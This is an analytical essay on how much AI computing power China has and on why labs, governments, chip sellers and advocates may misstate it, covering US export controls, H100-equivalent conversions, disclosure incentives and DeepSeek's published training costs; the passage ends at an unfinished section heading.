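# Incentives to misstate China's AI compute, and how to correct for them

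## AI chips, export controls and how compute is counted

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said that the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips but could not talk about them because US export rules barred it from having them. DeepSeek would have had a reason to keep quiet about such chips, but it also had no easy way to disprove the claim if it was false.

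AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, and the computing power these chips supply is usually called compute. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after chips. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Americans have argued ever since about whether the limits work. Much of that argument depends on how much compute China has. Nobody outside a few companies and agencies knows, and the available figures often count different things.

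### Four ways to get compute

The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count China's chips from the bottom up. It splits the supply into chips bought legally from abroad, chips from Chinese companies, smuggled chips, and chips in other countries that Chinese firms use remotely.

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers, Nvidia and to a much smaller extent AMD, are public companies that file accounts. ChinaTalk is more confident in this part of its estimate than in any other.

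Chinese companies also design AI chips, the best known being Huawei's Ascend line. Calling these chips "domestic" is imprecise, because a Chinese designer could have them made by a foundry (a contract chip factory) in another country. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary in the National Law Review, lists this among the ways around American limits that Washington has recently tried to close. Chips made this way would be included in a count of the designer's sales but not in a count of Chinese factories' output.

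Smuggling is one form of diversion, which means sending chips to a buyer or country other than the one declared or licensed. Smugglers mostly carry the powerful restricted chips (the H100 and H200, and more recently the B200), since chips that customers can buy openly aren't worth the risk.

With remote access, a Chinese firm rents time on chips in a data centre abroad and uses them over a network, so no chips enter China. National Law Review attributes the growth of this business to a gap in the rules. From October 2023 American chips could not go to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rules did not specify whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Many companies concluded that Chinese firms could still rent it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, well out of proportion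 to their economies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. It placed roughly three-quarters of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia. These forecasts predate the American rule of November 2026 against remote access, so the 2027 figure in particular may not hold.

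### Produced, installed, usable, rented

A newspaper report that China "has" a million AI chips could mean a year's production or the number installed in data centres. These two figures can differ severalfold and both be correct. Production starts with bare processors that need memory and packaging before they can be used, so part of one year's output reaches data centres only the next year, and some never does. The installed stock builds up over several years and shrinks as chips fail or owners retire them.

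Only part of the installed stock is much use for training frontier models, those close to the best in the world. Such training needs thousands of chips working together over fast links. Chips scattered across small data centres, or of several incompatible makes, can answer users' questions well but cannot easily be combined for one large training run. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the American limits, is also much less useful for training than for inference, the running of a finished model. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 but generous memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference.

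Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are hard to count. They may be in Malaysia and belong to a Singaporean company. Customs records of chips entering China exclude them, whereas ChinaTalk includes them because it counts what Chinese firms can use. A rented chip can also serve a Chinese customer one month and an Indonesian customer the next, so the natural unit would be hours of use, but hardly anyone publishes that figure.

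### The H100-equivalent

Chips also differ so much in power that their number alone tells a reader little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), and ChinaTalk does the same. The conversion factor is a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision, divided by those of one H100. (Precision is the number of binary digits that the chip uses to store each number. Fewer digits make the arithmetic faster and coarser.)

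Nvidia's published peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100 and 296 trillion for the H20. So:

1 H20 = 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15 H100e

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. This figure comes from a model, so it is not accurate to the last digit. Multiplying it by the factor gives about 224,000 H100e. The table applies the same conversion to all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's estimate.

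| Chip | H100e per chip | Open sale to China ended | Estimated purchases | In H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 0.32 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1.00 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | varies | varies | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| All | | | about 1,970,000 | about 460,000 |

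The same imports are thus nearly two million chips or 460,000 H100e, depending on who is counting. H20s make up three-quarters of the chips and a little under half of the arithmetic. (ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the H100e total, the range in which it puts a 90% chance of finding the true value, runs from 395,000 to 570,000.)

American export law uses a related unit, total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review gives the formula as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the operation. Each step counts as two operations, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which makes it worth 36,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 2.3 H100s. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, uses about 2.5 for the same chip, a difference of about a tenth. Comparing TPPs doesn't work for some newer chips. The B300's TPP of 54,000 appears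 to be based on 4-bit arithmetic, at which the chip is faster, so dividing it by the H100's 8-bit figure would overstate the B300's relative performance.

The H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, which is why the H20 rates so low in the table. It also leaves out networking, so the H800 counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia deliberately slowed the links between H800s, and slow links hurt most in large training runs. Software is not counted either. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports a general view that the H200 keeps an advantage over Huawei's Ascend chips in software, in networking across large clusters and in performance per watt, though the gap narrows where engineers have tuned a Chinese system closely. If so, one H100e of Ascend chips will usually do less training than one H100e of Nvidia chips. Finally, the unit does not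 reflect utilisation, the share of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Ten thousand H100s running at 20% of their peak do the same work as five thousand at 40%, but count as twice as many H100e. Chips that have not yet been installed also count in full.

With those caveats, ChinaTalk's total for all four routes is roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Most of that comes from domestic chips and remote access, the two routes without sales records as good as Nvidia's.

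### Which holdings became sensitive, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. In October 2022 it restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of their links to other chips, which ended open sales of the A100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but had slower links.

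BIS closed that gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the main change was to replace link speed with performance density, roughly a chip's performance for its size, as the test. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop shipments through third parties. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, and Nvidia brought out the H20. These dates matter when reading a Chinese lab's account of its hardware, because a lab can say publicly that it bought H800s in the summer of 2023, but has to explain where it got any H100s, which have the same peak 8-bit speed.

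Washington stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring licences, then agreed that summer to grant some. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules further. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, qualifies, but the B200 does not. A seller may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the applicant must list remote users in China and several other countries. The revision kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China.

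A licence, however, does not guarantee delivery. Tang and Tran cite researchers who thought the policy would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, but also describe reports that Beijing was approving imports selectively and sometimes tying them to purchases of Chinese chips. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its count because no one had confirmed them. The numbers of H200s licensed, ordered and delivered are separate, and it is not always clear which one a news story gives.

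In June 2026 BIS issued guidance on Chinese firms' purchases abroad. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains, chips for a company with a Chinese parent already needed a licence wherever they went. Beijing objected, though lawyers saw a clarification rather than a new curb, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

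Chinese companies could still rent computing power, which BIS addressed with a remote-access rule. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved, so the threshold equals 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 334 B200s. This is low compared with the holding that Wang ascribed to DeepSeek, which would be some 66 times as large. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. The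 rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems if the operator files a report.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. No licence is needed under this requirement if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved parties, but Morrison Foerster and National Law Review list only the other five countries. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence.

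The rule was in force at the start of December 2026, but public comment was open until 19 January 2027 and BIS can still amend it. The United States was also acting against suspected diverters. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that on 24 November it put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, on the US trade blacklist with six related entities.

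In the most contentious part of the rule, BIS asserts that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies in breach to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS previously advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, and that the agency had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access. Morrison Foerster calls the new reading contestable. Whichever reading is right, a company's lawyers may now prefer it not to mention a rental contract that it would have described freely in 2025.

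### Why two figures differ

An imaginary Chinese lab owns 10,000 H800s and 20,000 H20s and rents 5,000 B200s in Malaysia. One reporter writes that it owns 30,000 chips. Another converts those chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) and gets 13,000. A third includes the rented chips and gets about 24,000 H100e. All three figures are correct, but they measure different quantities.

An analyst working from shipping records might make a large but unintentional error by mistaking the H20s for H800s and crediting the lab with 30,000 H100e in China.

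If the lab publishes a technical paper in which it reports training its model on H800s but omits the B200s it used for preliminary experiments, readers will underestimate its compute even though every sentence is true. Such selective silence differs from a slanted choice of true facts, in which the speaker misleads through what they include. Someone who wants the lab to look formidable cites "35,000 Nvidia chips", while someone who wants it to look starved cites "13,000 H100-equivalents", each knowing how the audience will interpret the figure. The lab would be stating a falsehood if it announced that it rents nothing abroad.

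Of the five explanations, only the silence, the slanting and the falsehood are misstatements. A misstatement does not require a plan to deceive. A press officer who leaves out the rented chips from habit or on legal advice gives the public the same wrong number as one who means to mislead. Outsiders cannot always tell which explanation applies. Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s may have been correct, an honest mistake or a misstatement. Wang may also have been counting all of DeepSeek's chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and H20, and using the name of the best-known one.

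## Why each party may gain from a wrong number

DeepSeek could have answered Wang by publishing a list of its chips. Whether a lab gains from this depends on who reads the list and what they can do to the lab.

### When disclosure pays

A lab gains by disclosing its chips if

benefit > (chance of punishment if it discloses − chance if it keeps quiet) × cost of the punishment

In an example with invented numbers, a lab holds 5,000 restricted chips without a licence. Publishing its holdings would be worth $20 million to the lab, because engineers and investors like good hardware. If the US government blacklisted it, the lab would lose $200 million. The chance of blacklisting is 10% if the lab keeps quiet and 60% if it publishes. Publishing would therefore add an average cost of (0.60 − 0.10) × $200 million = $100 million, five times the benefit, so the lab keeps quiet.

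Now suppose outsiders learn to detect restricted chips from the model files the lab releases, and the chance of punishment rises to 55% even if the lab says nothing. Publishing then adds only 5 percentage points of risk, or $10 million, so the lab does better to publish. Something like this may be starting to happen. Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* describes an analysis from November 2026 that found apparent traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, though the traces do not show that anyone broke export law. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had already publicly accused one of the labs, Moonshot AI, of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

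The lab can also publish a total without a breakdown. If it owns another 10,000 Nvidia chips that it bought legally, it could announce "15,000 Nvidia chips". That would impress investors nearly as much as the full list, but Washington would learn much less from it.

| What the lab publishes | Benefit | Added chance of punishment | Average cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 0 points | $0 | $0 |
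| Total only | $15 million | 5 points | $10 million | $5 million |
| Total and breakdown | $20 million | 50 points | $100 million | −$80 million |

With these numbers, the lab does best by publishing only the total. It could do better to publish nothing if the numbers were different, but the breakdown will usually be the dangerous part to disclose.

### Reading silence

Economists have worked out when it is sound to infer that someone who withholds information, such as a lab that won't list its chips, must be hiding something. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them, for instance because the buyer can test it. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published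 a similar result the same year.

To see why, suppose four labs have 0, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 unlicensed chips, and each can prove its number for free. If all four keep quiet, a regulator who knows the four numbers but not which lab has which will estimate that each has 4,000, the average. The labs with 0 and 1,000 therefore gain by disclosing their numbers. That raises the average for the two silent labs to 7,500, so the lab with 5,000 discloses too. The regulator can then infer that the remaining lab has 10,000, even if it stays silent.

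Chinese labs do not meet these conditions. They have no accepted auditor to verify their numbers, and a full list would reveal their plans to competitors. A lab that rents through a broker may not know which chips it is using. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models that last case as a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result keeps quiet and passes for one with an inconclusive result, so buyers cannot treat silence as proof of a bad product. Sellers therefore always withhold some information.

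How much can be inferred from a lab's silence depends on how often labs without unlicensed chips are silent too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of labs hold unlicensed chips and all of those keep quiet. If 10% of the other labs also keep quiet, 81% of the silent labs hold unlicensed chips (0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.07)). If 60% of the others keep quiet, only 42% of the silent labs do (0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.42)). Silence is probably weak evidence, as in the second case, because AI companies in any country seldom itemise their hardware.

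Milgrom's buyer and seller also agree on what would be bad news, but a Chinese lab's audiences don't. An investor may take the lab's silence to mean that it has too few chips, while an American official may take it to mean that the lab has chips it shouldn't have.

### Claims that nobody can check

An executive on a podcast can give any figure for China's compute, and the listener usually has no way to check it. Economists call such free, unverifiable claims cheap talk. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a well-informed speaker will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies, and that the speaker's claims carry less information as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected part of the proof, but the theorem stands.)

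Suppose that China's compute could be anything from 0 to 4 million H100e, with every value equally likely. An official wants to know the true figure. An industry speaker knows it but wants the official to believe a figure 400,000 higher. For both, losses grow with the square of the error. If the speaker named exact figures, the official would subtract 400,000, the speaker would add more to compensate, and exact figures would soon carry no information. At most two claims stay credible, "low" for anything below 1.2 million and "high" for anything above. The official takes the middle of each range, 0.6 million or 2.6 million. If the truth is exactly 1.2 million, the speaker wants the official to believe 1.6 million, which is halfway between those two estimates, so the speaker has no reason to prefer either claim.

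If what the two want differs by 80,000, the speaker could credibly distinguish up to five ranges, but at a gap of 1 million or more, the speaker's claims would carry no information.

The official in this model knows how biased the speaker is, but a newspaper reader may not, so an exaggerated figure can mislead the reader as the speaker intended.

*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models a speaker with two channels, only one of which carries a penalty for misreporting. Nvidia has something like both. Its sales accounts, which could bring lawsuits if false, deserve more trust than its executives' remarks about Chinese competitors. But the accounts cover only what Nvidia sold and to whom, not where a reseller later sent the chips.

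### Who gains from which error

The table lists the main parties' incentives. Most entries are inferences from a party's position, and none shows that anyone acted on the incentive.

| Speaker | Main audience | Gains from | Counter-incentive | Penalty if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs | Washington, Beijing, investors | Understating restricted chips; calling compute ample before investors | Pleading shortage may win import permits | Blacklisting, loss of rented chips, orders from Beijing, investor lawsuits |
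| Huawei | Chinese buyers, Beijing | Overstating output and performance | High figures invite tighter US controls | Disappointed customers; little added legal risk |
| Chinese authorities | Washington, Chinese firms | Overstating self-reliance | Hiding strength may delay new controls | Lost credibility |
| US chip sellers | Washington, investors | Overstating Chinese chip output, understating diversion | Officials and investors resent hidden dealings with China | Export fines, investor lawsuits |
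| Rival US labs | Washington, the public | Overstating how close China is and how much it owes to diverted chips | Their own investors want to hear that the lead is safe | Lost credibility |
| US officials | Congress, the president | Whatever supports current policy | Congress or a successor may open the files | Hearings, loss of office |
| Advocates of tighter controls | Congress, donors | Understating Chinese output, overstating smuggling | Rampant smuggling suggests that controls can't work | Lost credibility |
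| Advocates of more sales | Congress, the White House | Overstating Chinese output, understating smuggling | A self-sufficient China would not come to depend on US chips | Lost credibility |

Chinese labs have the hardest balance to strike because they answer to two governments. Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Several had planned to order tens of thousands. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that the authorities then told state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. In January 2026, officials told some companies that they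 would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). So a lab may prefer not to draw Beijing's attention to its H200s, even if they are licensed and it has no reason to hide them from Washington.

Beijing also loosens its restrictions on chip purchases when companies run short. Liu, in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, reported in September 2026 that the government might let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip as they struggled to get enough computing power. A lab that wants such permission gains by complaining of a shortage.

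Investors prefer to hear that compute is ample, but a listed company also has to warn them of risks. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that on the day the American remote-access rule took effect, Alibaba announced strong growth in its AI cloud business and warned that the new rules might affect some of its data centre plans. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* quotes a blunter comment on the curbs from Martin Lau of Tencent, "It sets everyone back in China." Telling investors about a setback goes against a company's interest, so Lau's statement deserves some weight, but less than if he hadn't said the setback affected all of Tencent's Chinese competitors too.

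Anonymous warnings are harder to weigh. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power. The warning would worry investors but might help Moonshot in Beijing. Without knowing who spoke, a reader can't tell which audience the speaker had in mind.

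Huawei has reason to play up its chips to customers and play them down when US officials are paying attention. In a December 2025 letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), complained that Huawei was quick to present its Ascend 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips. Yet in the headline of the article he cites as evidence, Huawei's chief executive accuses the United States of exaggerating the company's achievements.

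*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China, as the weaker side, should hide both its strengths and its weaknesses. For example, China might disguise a large computing cluster as an aluminium smelter, since both use enormous amounts of electricity. The paper reasons from what a Chinese planner would want and offers no evidence that Beijing has done this. Its argument is also hard to test, because it is consistent with any Chinese figure, high or low.

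American chip sellers want to sell more to China, and those sales are easier to justify if China can manage without American chips. They also want officials to believe that few chips are diverted. Nvidia said in 2025 it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. But a seller that looks careless may lose its licences. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia, under growing scrutiny, told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

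Among American labs, Anthropic has argued most prominently for tight controls. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, sets out Anthropic's argument that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which leaves the United States limited time to use its lead in compute. On this view, the United States can slow its own labs for safety only if China slows down too. Anthropic may well believe this, but tight controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so its figures need the same checks as Nvidia's.

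### One total, opposite policies

Supporters and opponents of export controls can each use either a high or a low figure for China's compute, though one might expect supporters to prefer a low figure and opponents a high one.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued on a podcast that China already had enough compute to build frontier AI, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. If he is right, US export controls have failed and Washington might as well drop them. But someone who favours controls can accept the same high estimate and argue for better enforcement, because China smuggled or rented some of those chips.

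A low figure can also be used to argue for or against selling chips to China. Moolenaar's December letter opposed H200 sales on the grounds that China was far behind and that controls had kept it there. The House Select Committee on the CCP announced the letter under a headline crediting American export controls for China's lag. But a low figure can also suggest that selling is safe, because a country that makes few chips of its own will depend on American ones and won't catch up quickly. Moolenaar had made a limited version of this argument in an August letter, also from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and recommended selling China chips slightly better than its own. The two letters are compatible because he considered the H200 generations ahead of anything Chinese factories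 could make, but his belief that Chinese output was low did not by itself determine which sales he would support.

Even reports of smuggling can help either side of the debate over export controls. Moolenaar took reports that DeepSeek relied on smuggled chips as a sign that the controls were having an effect. An opponent could cite the same reports as evidence that the controls don't keep chips out of China.

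The split between domestic and smuggled chips is harder to use in support of opposite policies. Strong domestic production suggests that controls only cost American companies sales, whereas heavy smuggling suggests that better enforcement would slow China down. An advocate of sales and an advocate of enforcement could agree that there are 2 million H100e inside China, of which 400,000 are legal imports. The first might say that 1.5 million are domestic and 100,000 smuggled, while the second says 800,000 of each, which is eight times as much smuggling.

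If interests distort the published estimates, the distortion should appear more in this split than in the total. Sources that favour sales should give high estimates for domestic chips and low ones for smuggled chips, and sources that favour enforcement should do the reverse. A wide spread in the estimates for each part would confirm this only if the disagreements lined up with the sources' interests. Honest analysts also disagree more about smuggling than about totals, since nobody records smuggling and errors in the parts partly cancel when added together.

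### When a law depends on the estimate

China's total compute would become worth misstating if a law depended on it. Moolenaar proposed something close to this in his August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Besides the limit on each chip's performance, he wanted to cap China's aggregate compute at 10% of the American level. BIS would add up China's own chip production and the chips sold into China, and could refuse licences that took the sum too high. The intelligence agencies would supply the figures in an annual assessment.

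Suppose the United States has 20 million H100e, so that China's limit is 2 million (invented numbers again). If the agencies estimate China's domestic chips at 1.2 million H100e, American companies may sell it 800,000. If the agencies estimate 1.6 million, the companies may sell only 400,000. The H200 counts as one H100e, so at $30,000 a chip the difference is $12 billion in sales.

The cap would reverse some of the incentives in the table. Nvidia now gains when Washington believes Huawei makes many chips, because its sales to China then look harmless. Under the cap, every Ascend chip in the official estimate would displace an American one, so Nvidia would want the estimate to be low. Huawei would gain from overstating its output both by impressing buyers and by shutting out a competitor. American companies would also have reason to overstate compute in the United States, since a higher American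 total would raise the limit.

The choice of unit alone could decide whether the cap has any effect, and Moolenaar did not specify a unit for the aggregate. He compared Huawei's 200,000 chips with the around 14 million that American companies were deploying that year, a ratio of 1.4%. CSIS projected 4.6 million AI chips in China and 14.3 million in the United States at the end of 2025, a ratio of 32% even without smuggled chips. But the Chinese figure includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, which would come to only 285,000 H100e at the H20's rate of 0.15.

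The result also depends on which chips are counted. The proposed sum does not mention smuggled or rented chips. Rhodium Group includes both and finds that the United States will have six times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, or twelve times if Washington enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. China would have about 17% of the American level in the first case, which is above the cap, and 8% in the second, which is below it.

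Moolenaar's letter was only a proposal, but the remote-access rule already applies a compute threshold to individual data centres. Their operators have a reason to under-report the capacity they provide to Chinese customers.

### The missile gap

The US government made a large error of this kind during the Cold War. A month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, a panel of experts known as the Gaither Committee warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon threaten the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. In 1961 it had about four ready for use.

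Several parties gained from the high numbers. The US Air Force, which gave some of the highest, wanted money for bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, tended to give lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap", and historians still argue about how much he knew of the truth. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which hid how few he had.

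Much of the error could have happened without anyone lying. The 1958 estimate was of what Soviet industry could build if it tried, but politicians treated it as a forecast of what Soviet industry would build. Readers could make the same mistake with estimates of how many chips Huawei could make. A few years before 1958, analysts had overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet after a spy plane photographed a single airfield. They assumed other airfields held similar numbers, but the entire fleet was at that one.

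Satellite photographs did most to correct the missile estimates. The Corona satellites began returning film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still several times too high. Even after this correction, the Kennedy administration went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Satellite images can reveal a missile base because it is large and doesn't move. They can also show a data centre and its power supply, but not which chips are inside or who is renting them.

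## What Chinese AI labs and authorities disclose about their own compute

Chinese labs disclose figures for their compute in several ways, and publishing a false figure is riskier in some than in others. A company that lies in a prospectus, the document it publishes before selling shares to the public, risks fines and lawsuits. A lab that lies in a scientific journal risks a retraction, and the journal's reviewers can ask for missing figures, though they can't inspect the data centre. Nobody has to approve the technical reports that labs post online with their models, but thousands of engineers read them and some would notice an impossible number. Labs usually risk little by giving reporters false figures.

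### DeepSeek's figures for R1 and V3

DeepSeek is not a listed company, so the strictest outside check on its figures came from the journal Nature, which published a paper on its R1 model in September 2025. The version DeepSeek had posted online that January omitted the training cost, according to a Reuters story on CTV News. DeepSeek gave the cost as $294,000 in a supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It said it had used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1.

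DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general model released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a separate and much larger budget for V3. The table shows both budgets. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour.

| Step | H800s | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,048 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | not separately stated | 119,000 | $238,000 |
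| V3, final tuning | not separately stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 512 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training data for R1 | not separately stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| All | | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

V3's share is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million. Readers can check its main training against the size of the job. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter (a number inside the model that it uses on a given piece of text) and each token (a word or part of one). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

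6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

To finish in 2.664 million GPU-hours, DeepSeek's training run would have had to average about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak, which good engineers can reach. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a somewhat different formula and predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

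So 2,048 H800s could have trained V3 in just under two months, as DeepSeek said. The arithmetic doesn't establish which other chips DeepSeek had or how it used them. DeepSeek disclosed in the Nature supplement that it also used A100s for preparatory experiments with a smaller model, but did not say how many or for how long. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) had already reported in January that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company owned 10,000 A100s, although CTV News called the supplement the company's first acknowledgement that it owned any. The journal paper thus gave some support to Liang's earlier remark to the press, which is the easiest kind of statement to make.

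At 0.32 H100e each, 10,000 A100s equal 3,200 H100e. Adding the 2,048 H800s brings the total DeepSeek has acknowledged to about 5,200 H100e, roughly a tenth of the 50,000 H100s Wang attributed to it. Other outside estimates of its holdings are also much higher than the acknowledged total.

Both chips were once sold openly in China, and The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed DeepSeek's H800s arrived before the restrictions. DeepSeek therefore named only chips that it could safely admit to having. It would have published the same list whether or not it was hiding restricted chips.

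### From one run to a whole programme

In the V3 report, DeepSeek called $5.576 million its "total training costs", then added that the sum excluded earlier research and trial runs. The sum also excludes the purchase price of the hardware. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips used for training would cost $61 million, not counting servers, buildings or electricity.

R1 started from V3, but its budget excludes V3's training. V3's budget in turn excludes the training of an earlier R1-series model, whose reasoning skills were used in V3's final tuning. DeepSeek put that tuning at 5,000 GPU-hours, which can hardly include training the earlier model.

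*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, illustrates how much work is left out when a lab counts only the final run. To choose one setting for one stage of tuning, the team tried four values at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 GPU-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek listed for all of V3's final tuning, although Olmo 3 is a far smaller model. The team preferred to report how many days the work took because a single dollar figure hides such costs.

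Journalists often dropped DeepSeek's caveats. Gizmodo headlined its story about the $294,000 figure *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek*. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the figure with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion. But $294,000 was the price of turning an existing model, V3, into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made this clear by adding the roughly $6 million for V3. The Decoder noted that outside estimates for V3 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The range is probably this wide because the higher estimates include research or hardware.

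DeepSeek's figures seem to be correct for the one training run they cover. But DeepSeek gained when people misread them as the full cost, because a lab that can match American models for $6 million looks brilliant and makes export controls look futile. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by an AI governance researcher, questions the R1 paper's cost claims and calls for independent audits. An audit could confirm the GPU-hours, but readers would still need to know that they cover only one run.

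### What listed companies tell investors

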